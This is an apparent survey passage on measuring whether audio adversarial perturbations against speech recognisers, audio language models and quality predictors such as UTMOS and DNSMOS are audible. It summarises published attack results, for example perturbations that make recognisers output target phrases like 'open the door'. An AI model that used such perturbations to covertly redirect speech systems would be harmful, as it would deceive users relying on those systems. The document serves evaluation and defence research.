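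STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts how much speech people can understand, not how good it sounds. It splits the clean and perturbed recordings into frequency bands and measures how closely the rise and fall of energy in each band matches over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. The standard program first discards frames where the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame, so a hiss confined to these pauses doesn't affect the score. A high score is therefore useful evidence that people can still follow the words, but it reveals little about whether they hear the perturbation.

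NISQA and UTMOS are neural networks trained to predict listeners' ratings. NISQA also gives separate scores for noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness. UTMOS was trained on synthetic speech from 187 systems, and its ranking of systems correlated with listeners' rankings at above 0.9. Neither network uses the clean clip, so their scores can't show that two recordings sound the same. They are better suited to testing whether a recording sounds plausible on its own, and a paper that uses them this way should also report the clean clip's score for comparison.

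Google's Zimtohrli (Alakuijala, Bruse and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of the six. It splits each recording into 128 bands modelled on the inner ear and adds a second path that imitates the eardrum. It also adds a small noise floor, so that extremely faint sounds hardly count, and compares the resulting spectrograms using a modified version of NSIM, the relative of SSIM that ViSQOL also uses. Alakuijala, Bruse and colleagues tuned it on ten collections of listeners' ratings to put recordings in the right order, so its values have no built-in point at which a difference becomes inaudible.

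Alakuijala and colleagues tested it on four other collections. The table gives the linear correlation with listeners' ratings.

| Test material | Pairs | POLQA | Zimtohrli | ViSQOL, speech mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated damage and live calls, first set | 240 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Simulated damage and live calls, second set | 240 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Emotional speech, compressed | 216 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
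| Music, compressed | 30 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

For speech, Zimtohrli is only slightly better than ViSQOL and clearly worse than POLQA. Its best result comes from just 30 pairs of music clips made with two compression methods, one of which sounded clearly worse, so a score could do well there mainly by telling the two methods apart. POLQA is proprietary, but Zimtohrli's code is open, so other researchers can inspect it and repeat the measurements.

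### PESQ after its withdrawal

ITU deleted its PESQ standard on 5 January 2024 and now refers users to POLQA (*Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)*, 2024). It had proposed the deletion in *TSB Circular 141* (2023) because PESQ gives unreliable results for internet and mobile calls, where software stretches the audio in time, fills in lost packets and adjusts the volume. Many researchers still use PESQ, partly because it makes new results comparable with old ones.

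Papers that report PESQ scores need to say which version they used, because two papers could report quite different scores for the same audio. ITU found that its wideband program fed audio into the loudness model at too high a level, which exaggerated the damage and made scores 0.8 points too low on average. The 2018 correction lowers that level by 12 dB. *Navigating PESQ* (2025) introduces an open implementation with this correction and notes that no other open implementation includes it.

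POLQA covers a wider range of frequencies and newer kinds of telephone damage, but it is not an obvious solution for adversarial audio. ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018) warns that POLQA is less sensitive to very low noise floors in fullband mode than in narrowband mode, and many attacks leave a faint, steady hiss. Fullband mode is also meant for a reference with frequencies up to 20,000 Hz. Most attacks on recognisers use recordings with nothing above 8,000 Hz, which would score lower against such a reference even before any attack.

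Szurley and Kolter state that PESQ "eliminates the need for human listening tests". They attacked a version of the DeepSpeech recogniser with and without masking, using 100 clips and the target phrase "open the door". Both attacks succeeded on every clip. Masking lowered the average SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the noise had about 2.4 times as much energy relative to the speech, but PESQ rose from 3.3 to 4.0.

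This shows that SNR and a hearing-based score can disagree, and PESQ may well correctly identify which attack sounds better. But PESQ can't replace listeners, because Szurley and Kolter shaped the perturbation with one model of masking and judged it with another model of hearing, and the two models may share errors.

In their spectrograms, masking moved most of the perturbation to higher frequencies, especially where there was no speech. The scale they describe, from 0.5 to 4.5, resembles that of the original narrowband PESQ. If they used that version, PESQ strongly weakened much of the perturbation before comparing the recordings, though a listener with headphones could hear it.

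The ITU says that even POLQA cannot replace tests with people. In the earlier result from de Oliveira and colleagues, speech produced by their network scored high on PESQ, but experts rated it below the untreated noisy recordings.

Limiting such scores has not guaranteed clean audio. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Whispering Under the Eaves* that some attacks limit SNR or PESQ, but most existing adversarial audio still has harsh noise that makes the words hard to follow. They were presenting a rival method, so they had some reason to stress the faults of earlier ones.

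### Fooling the learned predictors

A neural network that predicts quality can itself be attacked. Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022), in *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, attacked DNSMOS, a network that rates a recording's speech, background and overall quality from 1 to 5 without a reference. They tried to push every rating above 3 down to 1 and all others up to 5, while keeping the perturbation's loudest sample at least 30 dB below the clip's loudest sample. In one example, a perturbation at −36 dB lowered the three ratings from 4.06, 4.16 and 3.73 to about 1.

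Thirty-five people then judged whether the clips in each of 30 pairs were identical. The clips differed in 21 pairs and were the same in 9. No pair received more than 10 "different" answers, and one of the two pairs that received 10 was identical. This is fairly good evidence that the changes were not obvious.

Lin and colleagues' statistical test is weaker. They compared each listener's number of correct answers, which ranged from 8 to 17, with the 15 expected from guessing. But someone who heard no difference and always answered "identical" would get only 9 right. A listener with 17 correct answers could have recognised all 9 identical pairs and heard the change in 8 of the others, so a score close to 15 doesn't show that the listener was guessing.

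Lin and colleagues also retrained DNSMOS on altered clips, which cut its average error on new altered clips by more than half. However, they had made those test clips to fool the original network. An attacker would target the retrained one, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would withstand that.

The opposite failure is more worrying when judging audio adversarial examples, because a noisy recording with a high score would look like a successful attack. Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, looked for both failures using 30 clips of three to five seconds, each from a different speaker and with a UTMOS score between 4 and 5. They tried to damage the audio while keeping its score and, in separate experiments, to lower the score while keeping the quality. They altered the waveform, a mel spectrogram or the internal codes of EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, and tracked quality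 with PESQ.

All three methods damaged the audio without lowering its UTMOS score. When Huang and Toda altered the waveform directly, the first step filled the clip with strong white noise, and both UTMOS and PESQ fell sharply. Further small adjustments brought UTMOS back up while PESQ stayed low. They left these clips out of their listening test because they considered the damage so severe, so the evidence for it is PESQ and their own listening.

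Lowering the score without harming the quality was harder. Fourteen people each rated 80 clips, ten from each of eight groups, on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for four of the groups.

| Clips | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| EnCodec codes altered, stronger penalty for change | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
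| EnCodec codes altered, weaker penalty for change | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

UTMOS scored the random noise higher than both sets of altered clips, although listeners rated the altered clips more than a point above the noise. Listeners also rated every altered group clearly below the originals, so none of the attacks fully preserved quality.

Huang and Toda still consider UTMOS usable for measuring systems that nobody has optimised against it, but advise caution in other cases. An attack on a speech recogniser doesn't normally target UTMOS, so its perturbations may not cause the same failure. But these perturbations are very different from the synthetic speech that UTMOS learned from, so a high score is weak evidence that the audio sounds clean.

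The same listening test is good evidence for PESQ, which correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.90 across single clips and 0.96 across groups. Huang and Toda had not optimised the audio against PESQ. But the altered groups had average ratings from 1.96 to 3.61, so the damage was easy to hear in every group. PESQ could rank such clips correctly and still miss a perturbation that listeners can only just detect.

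## How well the scores agree with listeners

Researchers usually judge a score by its correlation with listeners' ratings. In Huang and Toda's test, for example, PESQ had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings of single clips. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and the sign gives only the direction, so a measure that rises with damage, such as noise energy, should have a correlation with quality close to −1.

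### What a correlation can and cannot show

Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when each clip's score is plotted against its rating. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, so it is 1 when a higher score always goes with a higher rating, even if the points follow a curve.

Converting a measure of energy to decibels can change its Pearson correlation with listeners' ratings, but not its rank correlation. Suppose ratings of a hiss rise in exact proportion to its SNR, for equally loud clips spread evenly from 0 to 30 dB. The rank correlation between the ratings and the noise's RMS is then −1, but the Pearson correlation is −0.92, because each extra decibel of SNR lowers the RMS by less than the one before.

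Pooling different kinds of change can hide a good correlation between a score and listeners' ratings. Suppose listeners rate three hissy clips with SNRs of 20, 25 and 30 dB as 2, 3 and 4, and three clips with an echo, at 0, 5 and 10 dB, as 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1 within each kind but −0.48 over all six clips, because the echo clips have lower SNRs but higher average ratings. SNR would be a good guide to how loud to make the hiss but a bad one for choosing between hiss and echo. Pooling can also make a score look better than it is. If one kind of change sounds much worse than another, a score can correlate well with the ratings just by separating the two kinds.

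Even a high correlation does not establish the score at which a perturbation becomes audible. Adding 10 dB to every score leaves the correlation unchanged but moves that threshold by 10 dB. The correlation also depends on how widely the damage varies. A score with a correlation of 0.9 over clips that range from clean to ruined would have a correlation of about 0.38 over a fifth of that range, if its errors stayed the same size. Perturbations near the limit of hearing occupy a similarly narrow range, while Huang and Toda's result for PESQ comes from much more obvious damage.

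### Spoken commands and the −32 dB convention

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the convention that a perturbation is acceptable if its loudest sample is at least 32 dB below the loudest sample of the clip. They attacked a program that recognises commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop" in one-second recordings. Each perturbation was universal, meaning it was designed to work on any recording of a given command. For 7 of the program's 12 categories, the most effective perturbation changed the answer on more than 70% of recordings.

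These perturbations scored very well on the usual measure. Their mean level ranged from −48 to −40 dB across the 11 categories that contain speech, and between 89% and 99% of the recordings in each category met the −32 dB limit.

Eighteen people then took a listening test. Each did six ABX trials with clips from one loudness group, so each group had six listeners and 36 trials.

| Clean clip | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
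|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85–99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78–98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38–72% |

Six listeners are enough to show that people can hear a difference, since 35 correct answers out of 36 are very unlikely to come from guessing, but too few to establish that people can't hear one. Vadillo and Santana conclude that the altered and clean versions of the loud clips are indistinguishable, but a true success rate of 72% would mean that listeners heard the difference in 44% of trials, assuming they guessed in the rest. Many studies in this field have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked speech tokenizers, defend their panel of 20 by citing similar studies with 24 and 36 people.

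The medium group is probably the best evidence against the convention, because most of its clips probably met the −32 dB limit and listeners still picked out the altered version over 90% of the time. Some of the quiet clips may have broken the limit, since their lower peaks make the same perturbation more likely to exceed it.

Listeners could still understand the altered clips, misidentifying the command in 4 of 106, compared with 9 of 110 clean clips. They also rated how natural each clip sounded, from 1 (clearly altered by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly not). Among quiet clips, 87% of the altered ones scored 1 or 2, compared with 15% of the clean ones. Among loud clips, the altered ones scored 4 or 5 slightly more often than the clean ones.

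Before this experiment, Vadillo and Santana had tried perturbations made for individual recordings and judged them "undoubtedly imperceptible". They chose universal perturbations partly because those need more noise. Their results therefore give good reason to distrust the −32 dB limit, but they don't show that every attack within it is audible.

### Measuring the voice and the background separately

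Vadillo and Santana propose measuring the perturbation separately in the voiced part of the clip and in the background. They define the voiced part as a continuous stretch containing about 95% of the clip's energy. In each part, they compare the perturbation's average absolute sample and largest sample with the clip's.

In the voiced part, nearly all the perturbations were below −32 dB by either comparison. In the background, most were above −32 dB when measured by the average, and about half were above −20 dB.

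The audio demonstrations that accompany the preprint, also titled *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, give both figures for the same clips. These are some of them:

| Whole clip, largest samples | Background, average samples |
|---|---|
| −30 dB | −13 dB |
| −32 dB | −7 dB |
| −40 dB | −19 dB |
| −50 dB | −32 dB |

The clip at −32 dB scores slightly better than the one at −30 dB on the usual whole-clip measure, but its background figure is 6 dB worse. In the last example, the background figure reaches −32 dB only when the whole-clip figure falls to −50 dB.

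This proposal is sensible for the same reason that segmental SNR is useful. But Vadillo and Santana grouped their listening results by clip loudness. They did not report how well the background figure predicts which perturbations people detect, so there is no evidence yet that −32 dB is the right limit for the background either.

Finding the voice as a single continuous stretch also suits only short commands. In a sentence, that stretch would include the pauses between words, so a program would need to find each pause separately.

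The journal version (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) describes an experiment with 36 people instead of 18 and reaches the same conclusion about the usual measures. In the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021), Vadillo says that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

### Ninety clips with three kinds of change

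The study of spoken commands used the same general kind of perturbation in every clip. Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, a paper on attacks against programs that recognise speakers by voice. They made 30 clips with random noise and 30 with environmental sounds, such as wind, engines and music. For the other 30, they changed the rhythm of the speech or added a copy of it with the pitch shifted by 25 semitones, about two octaves.

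Thirty student volunteers compared each altered clip with its original and rated how similar the speakers sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). That rating is reasonable for an attack on speaker recognition, but it doesn't measure whether people notice the perturbation, since someone might hear wind behind a familiar voice and still give a 7.

The next table gives Pearson's correlation with the ratings, then Spearman's. The signal-to-carrier ratio is the same as SNR, since "carrier" here means any added sound. The L2 norm is the length of the perturbation vector, so it should correlate negatively with similarity.

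| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Pitch and rhythm | All 90 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-carrier ratio | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.42 | −0.10 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| L2 norm | −0.77 / −0.93 | 0.09 / −0.28 | −0.20 / −0.10 | −0.31 / −0.37 |
| Largest change to a sample | −0.67 / −0.92 | −0.54 / −0.48 | 0.07 / −0.01 | −0.41 / −0.46 |
| NISQA | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.39 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.14 |
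| Fitted regression | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.92 |

NISQA, a network that predicts speech quality without hearing the original, is a real example of the pooling problem. Its Pearson correlation with listeners' judgments is 0.93 for noise, 0.67 for environmental sounds and 0.39 for changes in pitch and rhythm, but 0.24 for all the clips together. It can rank clips fairly well within some kinds of change, but its scores are not comparable between kinds. This may be partly because these listeners were judging whether the voice had changed, while NISQA can give a high score to clear speech in the wrong voice.

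In a later study of attacks on speech recognisers, Jin and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to rate 25 clips, five clean and five from each of four attacks. Listeners rated the study's own attack 1.35 to 1.75 points above the other three, and NISQA also gave it the highest score of the four. This is only weak support for NISQA, because a random score would rank the same attack first a quarter of the time.

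The L2 norm agreed very well with listeners for noise, with a rank correlation of −0.93, but poorly for the other two kinds, as one would expect of a measure of energy.

The signal-to-carrier ratio's weak correlation with ratings of noisy clips (Pearson 0.25) is harder to explain, because the average ratings that Duan and colleagues plot for these clips improve gradually as the ratio rises. Differences in loudness between the originals could explain part of this discrepancy, since a louder original comes with louder noise at the same ratio. The correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.56, because there are only 30 noisy clips. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that SNR is useless for noise.

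The fitted regression is the hardest result to interpret. Duan and colleagues trained it on their own speech samples to predict ratings from features of the audio, and they mention no separate clips for testing it. If they tested it on its training clips, the 0.93 partly measures how closely it was fitted to those clips. Even with separate test clips, it would have had an advantage over NISQA and the simpler measures, because it was trained on the same three kinds of change and the same panel's ratings.

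### Eighteen thousand pairs of music clips

For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) made six altered versions of each of 3,000 ten-second music clips, giving 18,000 pairs of original and altered audio. The changes were two kinds of random noise, noise in a single critical band, a pitch shift, a speed change and compression, which evens out loud and soft passages. Liu and colleagues chose these to imitate common attacks but did not optimise any of them to fool a machine. A real attack could leave noise with a pattern that none of the six contains.

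The 200 volunteers used their own headphones. At least five of them rated each pair from 1 (identical) to 5 (dissimilar). In a separate forced-choice test, volunteers heard an original and two altered versions of it, then picked the version that sounded closer to the original. Testing all 15 pairs of versions for each original took 45,000 trials. The two tests averaged more than four hours of audio per person, so some answers probably came from tired listeners.

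| Measure | Rank correlation with forced-choice scores |
|---|---|
| SNR | 0.26 |
| Difference between logarithmic spectra | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance, best version | 0.44 |
| Simpler model trained by Liu and colleagues | 0.55 |
| Main model trained by Liu and colleagues | 0.65 |

The scores agreed less with the ordinary ratings, with correlations of 0.18 for SNR and 0.35 for the best version of Fréchet Audio Distance. Averages of about five ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation for every measure.

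The forced-choice scores have a different limitation in that they don't show whether people can hear a change at all. A version's score is the number of comparisons it won against the other five versions of the same clip, so the least terrible version wins all five even if all six are terrible. Liu and colleagues report that their main model also separates noticeable changes from imperceptible ones well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 81%. But they measured this against the forced-choice answers, which can't show where that boundary lies.

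SNR did so badly partly because the test included changes in pitch and speed. After either change, the waveform no longer lines up with the original, so SNR is around −3 dB whether the shift is slight or large. SNR would probably have done much better in a test with only added noise.

Fréchet Audio Distance, the best of the existing measures, compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from audio. Its result depends on the network. Liu and colleagues tried four and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.44. The result can depend even more on the background set, the collection of recordings used as a reference. *InvFlowFD* (2026) reports a listening test of small cut-and-paste edits to music, in which the distance's correlation with people's preferences (positive means agreement) was 0.43 with one background set and −0.87 with another. The distance is therefore hard to interpret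 when a paper doesn't name both the network and the background set.

Liu and colleagues' model had a large advantage over the others. They trained it on the same six kinds of change, used its agreement with listeners to decide when to stop training, and tested it on a fifth of the same data. They don't say whether they kept all versions of a track on the same side of the split. The model's design also includes an input for the perturbation's parameters, which nobody would have for an unknown attack. The 0.65 is good evidence that a model can learn to rank these six changes better than SNR can, but weak evidence that it would rank new attacks as well.

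### What the results imply for PSNR and SSIM

None of the three studies tested PSNR or SSIM by name. For PSNR, it is possible to work out much of the answer from the norms and SNRs. With a fixed peak and N samples,

PSNR = 20·log₁₀(peak) + 10·log₁₀(N) − 20·log₁₀‖δ‖₂.

If all the clips have the same length, PSNR ranks them in the opposite order to the L2 norm. The rank correlations from Duan and colleagues would become 0.93 for noise, 0.28 for environmental sounds, 0.10 for changes in pitch and rhythm, and 0.37 overall. These values are approximate because the original clips lasted between 5 and 15 seconds, and that difference in length can shift PSNR by up to 4.8 dB. The Pearson correlations cannot be converted this way because PSNR uses a logarithm.

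In the music study, PSNR would probably have agreed with listeners no better than SNR did. The two differ by a term that depends only on the original clip and the chosen peak, so they rank the altered versions of any one clip in the same order. The forced-choice scores compare only versions of the same clip, so differences in recording level between clips would add unrelated variation to PSNR. Its correlation with the scores would probably be 0.26 or a little lower.

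The study of spoken commands shows most clearly that listeners can hear a perturbation even when PSNR is high. Vadillo and Santana limited the L2 norm of each perturbation to 0.1. This limit must refer to samples between −1 and 1, since so small a change would round to zero on the integer scale. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so with a peak of 1 the PSNR was at least 62 dB. That is 22 dB above the 40 dB that people often call excellent for pictures, yet listeners picked out the altered version of quiet clips 97% of the time.

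The same limit applied to the loud clips, where listeners did little better than guessing. A fixed-peak PSNR can't explain this difference between loud and quiet clips, because it doesn't depend on how loud the clean clip is. SNR can explain at least part of it. Under Vadillo and Santana's loudness limits, the SNR was at least about 42 dB in the loud clips and probably below 30 dB in most of the quiet ones.

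In a more recent test, *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven kinds of perturbation the same RMS, and therefore the same fixed-peak PSNR. They asked 112 student volunteers to rate how noticeable the noise was, from 1 (completely imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable). Clean clips averaged 1.17. A perturbation with nearly all its energy between 5 and 20 Hz, below the normal range of hearing, averaged 1.33. The other six each averaged 3.75 or more.

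PSNR explains none of that difference. The low-frequency perturbation is an extreme case, though. Ordinary headphones and loudspeakers reproduce little sound below 20 Hz, so they may have removed much of the perturbation. The difference between two kinds of audible noise with the same PSNR would usually be smaller.

No similar calculation works for SSIM, because SSIM depends on how the perturbation varies with the clean clip in each window, and neither SNR nor a norm measures this. The closest evidence is SSIM's rank correlation of 0.66 in the earlier test on damaged music, but that test did not include adversarial perturbations.

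## Whose transcript counts: people, the attacked model or another recogniser

Papers usually use a transcript to show that an altered recording keeps its words. "The transcript is preserved" can mean that people, the attacked model or an independent recogniser still transcribe the same words. These transcripts can differ for the same recording.

### What each transcript should do

If an attack makes a recogniser transcribe "lock the front door" as "the weather is fine", it has changed the transcript as intended. That transcript therefore cannot show whether listeners still hear the original words.

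In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) compared DeepSpeech's transcripts of each recording before and after adding a perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only when the number of edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one was more than half the original's length. The attack succeeded on 89% of the test clips, with the perturbation at a mean level of about −32 dB on the peak-based scale.

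An audio language model can both transcribe speech and answer questions about it, so an attack could succeed without changing the transcript. For example, the attacked model might transcribe a customer's complaint correctly but answer yes when asked whether the customer is satisfied. The correct transcript would also be only indirect evidence of what listeners would hear, since it comes from the system under attack.

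| Attacked system | Listeners' transcript of the altered clip | Attacked system's output |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Should stay the same | Transcript must change |
| Audio language model | Should stay the same | Answer must change; transcript may stay the same |
| Speech denoiser | Should stay the same | Words in the output audio must change or become unintelligible |

An independent recogniser's transcript of the altered clip should also stay the same, but only because it stands in for the listeners.

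### Counting wrong words, letters and sentences

The word error rate is the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to turn the reference text into the transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference (N).

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Character error rate applies the same formula to characters, usually including spaces. Exact match is the share of transcripts with no errors. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test of synthetic speech, reports all three, along with the recogniser's error rate on natural speech.

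None of them measures meaning. Take the reference "you should not take these tablets with milk", which has eight words.

| Transcript | Edits | Word error rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| you should now take these tablets with milk | 1 substitution | 12.5% | Reversed |
| never swallow those pills with milk | 4 substitutions, 2 deletions | 75% | Intact |

A researcher who accepted any transcript with a word error rate below 20% would keep the dangerous one and reject the harmless one. The dangerous transcript's character error rate is even lower, at 2.3%, because one letter out of 43 characters is wrong. Exact match rejects both transcripts. Text-embedding similarity is meant to compare their meanings instead.

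Recognisers seldom paraphrase this freely, but they often write the same speech in different ways. If the reference is "okay I will be there at ten thirty" and the transcript is "ok I'll be there at 10:30", the word error rate is 63%. Researchers reduce this problem by normalising both texts first. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) lists the usual steps, such as removing punctuation and capitals and writing contractions and numbers in a consistent form. It warns that these steps can also remove details that help readers understand. Two papers with different normalisation rules can report different error rates for identical transcripts.

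In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) tested several measures against people's judgments of English transcripts. Word error rate matched those judgments least closely. They recommend character error rate as an alternative that needs little computation, alongside a measure of meaning. This seems sensible on average, since readers can understand a word despite a small misspelling, but it would not catch the change from "not" to "now".

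### Another recogniser as the judge

A second recogniser is much cheaper than a panel of listeners. Recognisers have largely replaced listeners in research on voice anonymisation, which disguises a speaker's identity but should keep the words. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 110 articles, of which 72% used a recogniser to measure intelligibility and less than 4% tested whether listeners understood the speech.

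They then ran such a test with native English speakers, who heard single words and chose between two that differed in one sound, such as "back" and "bag". The table shows the listeners' scores, converted to the share of correct answers, beside the word error rates from the field's standard evaluation.

| Speech | Listeners' correct answers | Recogniser's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 1.8% |
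| Anonymiser B4 | 93% | 5.9% |
| Anonymiser B5 | 89% | 4.4% |
| Anonymiser B2 | 86% | 10.0% |
| Anonymiser B3 | 85% | 4.3% |

The anonymiser B3 had the lowest word error rate and would rank first on that measure alone, but listeners understood it worst. This disagreement is probably due in part to the test material, because the recogniser transcribed whole sentences and could use the context, while the listeners heard isolated words.

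The recogniser used to check the words might also share the attacked model's flaws, in which case its transcript would be wrong even when people can still hear the words. In the 2019 study by Neekhara and colleagues, the loudest perturbation made for DeepSpeech fooled it on 88% of clips and fooled a recogniser of a different design on 63%. More recently, Nafez and colleagues found that perturbations made against a public recogniser work almost as well on private versions that companies have fine-tuned from it. Audio that Liao and colleagues altered to fool one size of Whisper also fooled other sizes and two recognisers of a different type.

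Choosing an unrelated recogniser reduces this risk but may create the opposite risk. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations made against other types of recogniser did not work on a small Whisper model. They suggest that Whisper's built-in language modelling may let it use the surrounding words to override damaged sound, though they also offer other explanations. If they are right, Whisper could transcribe a word correctly even when a listener couldn't make it out.

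*Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that recognisers fill gaps. Its system blanked out private details before sending speech to a cloud recogniser. The recogniser could still return plausible words for the missing parts, so the system had to remove them from the transcript. People also use context to fill gaps, and a recogniser doing this is a problem only when it succeeds more than listeners do or guesses differently.

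A recogniser can also transcribe speech that most people can't understand. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) tested a system adapted to one Czech speaker whose speech strangers find almost unintelligible. The system's character error rate was 0.565, compared with 1.182 for untrained listeners, whose transcripts contained many extra characters. Adapting the system to the speaker makes this an extreme case, but it shows that a machine transcript can be fairly good even when people can't follow the words.

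Sometimes a recogniser writes text that has no basis in the audio. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examines Whisper's transcripts of recordings without speech. Audio language models do the same. In one *HalluAudio* (2026) example, researchers gave 11 models a recording with no intelligible speech and asked what the speaker said. Six invented something, including "Thank you for watching!", and only one correctly reported white noise. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so six out of 11 is not a typical rate.

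Word error rate does not separate invented text from ordinary mishearing. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an example of each. In the mishearing, "a millimeter roughly equals" becomes "Miller made her roughly", and "twenty-fifth" gains an extra letter. In the invention, advice to take paracetamol and rest for two days becomes advice to take amoxicillin and have surgery immediately. The invention is far more dangerous, yet its word error rate is only 36%, compared with 56% for the mishearing. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, trace such inventions partly to a broader failure in which the transcript depends too little on the audio. When they deliberately caused that failure in two recognisers, the output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. A recogniser used as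 a judge may therefore produce either obvious nonsense or a believable sentence when it fails in this way.

Even without an attack, the result can depend on the recogniser. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), four systems left out 26% to 32% of the words in 16 whispered clips, while every other system left out at most 3%. The software around the model can also affect the result. On a larger set of whispered recordings, one installation of Whisper had a word error rate of 11.5%, and another, whose speech detector discarded some of the audio, had 42.9%. Both were below 2% on normal speech. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) found that changes in speaking rate affect Whisper's error rate differently from people's understanding, and advised caution about substituting a recogniser for listeners.

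Recognisers are also less reliable as judges when the words are rare. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran three recognisers on audiobooks read by people. The one they were testing as a judge missed 1.5% of common words but 33% of very rare ones, and all three missed the same 22% of the very rare words. An attack on a sentence full of names could therefore seem to damage words that the judge would have missed anyway.

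Researchers can correct for some of this by also running the judge on the clean clip. But ignoring the words it misses there could hide harm, because words that are hard to recognise may also be the first that a perturbation damages. When Borodin and colleagues tested synthetic speech, the other two recognisers found mistakes in 4% to 5% of the words that the judge had missed in the audiobook recordings, but in only 0.2% of the words it had heard.

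Using several recognisers helps too. Ménestrel and colleagues gave 12 recognisers the same two-word choices as their listeners. Without surrounding speech, the best single recogniser explained 24% of the variation in listeners' scores for individual recordings, and all 12 together explained 40%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and none of the recordings was adversarial.

### Asking listeners for the words

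Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested in *SirenAttack* whether people still hear the original words. They recruited 200 native English speakers on Mechanical Turk. Each person heard 20 clean and 20 altered recordings of one-word commands, with unlimited replays, and chose the word from a list of ten.

Listeners recognised 93.5% of the clean clips and 92% of the altered ones, and nobody heard the attacker's word. This is strong evidence that the attack left these commands almost intact. But the listeners were choosing from ten words, which is easier than writing down an unknown sentence, because someone who catches only the vowel in "stop" can rule out most of the alternatives. The result may not hold for longer speech with names or unstressed words such as "not".

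The altered clips were far from imperceptible, since 38.5% of participants called them a little noisy and another 10.5% called them noisy. Du and colleagues still consider the attack stealthy because most of these people blamed their equipment or something else, not the recording. That is better evidence of plausibility than of imperceptibility. The paper also does not report how often people heard noise in the clean clips.

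Du and colleagues also use the study to argue that an SNR below 20 dB can be acceptable. They attribute the 20 dB limit to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, a trade body for record companies. But the clips in the listening test came from their attack on one model, where the SNR averaged 22.4 dB. Their attacks on six other models averaged between 14 and 18 dB on the same set of commands, and the study does not show how well people would understand the clips from those attacks.

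A multiple-choice test can overestimate how much people understand, but a free transcription test can underestimate it, because people may understand part of a recording and still write nothing useful. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, demonstrated this with synthetic speech stripped of features that an older recogniser did not need. An earlier study had asked people to transcribe such recordings and concluded that 0% of them understood the speech. These recordings sound obviously strange, unlike audio adversarial examples, but they are a good test of how much understanding a transcript can miss.

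Lepori and Firestone ran five experiments with 100 people each, and about three-quarters of them passed the attention and sound checks. Guessing would give 50% correct in every task.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips is speech, when the other is the same clip backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
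| Same task, with the choices shown only after the clip | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The sums are the best evidence that people understood whole messages, because one misheard number usually changes the answer. Someone who heard only "minus" might guess that the smaller answer was right. Lepori and Firestone checked the trials where that guess would be wrong, and people were still right 67.8% of the time.

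These results show that some listeners understood some of the audio, but far from all of it. If people guessed whenever they didn't understand, 64.6% correct means they understood about 29% of the sums. The missing-word tasks also used familiar phrases, which Lepori and Firestone had chosen because listeners did best on them in an earlier experiment.

For audio adversarial examples, a test like this is most useful for checking whether people can hear a hidden sentence. Even if nobody writes the sentence down, some listeners may still recognise it in a list, so Yakura and Sakuma's test with a list of phrases is more convincing than blank transcripts alone.

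### When the output is also speech

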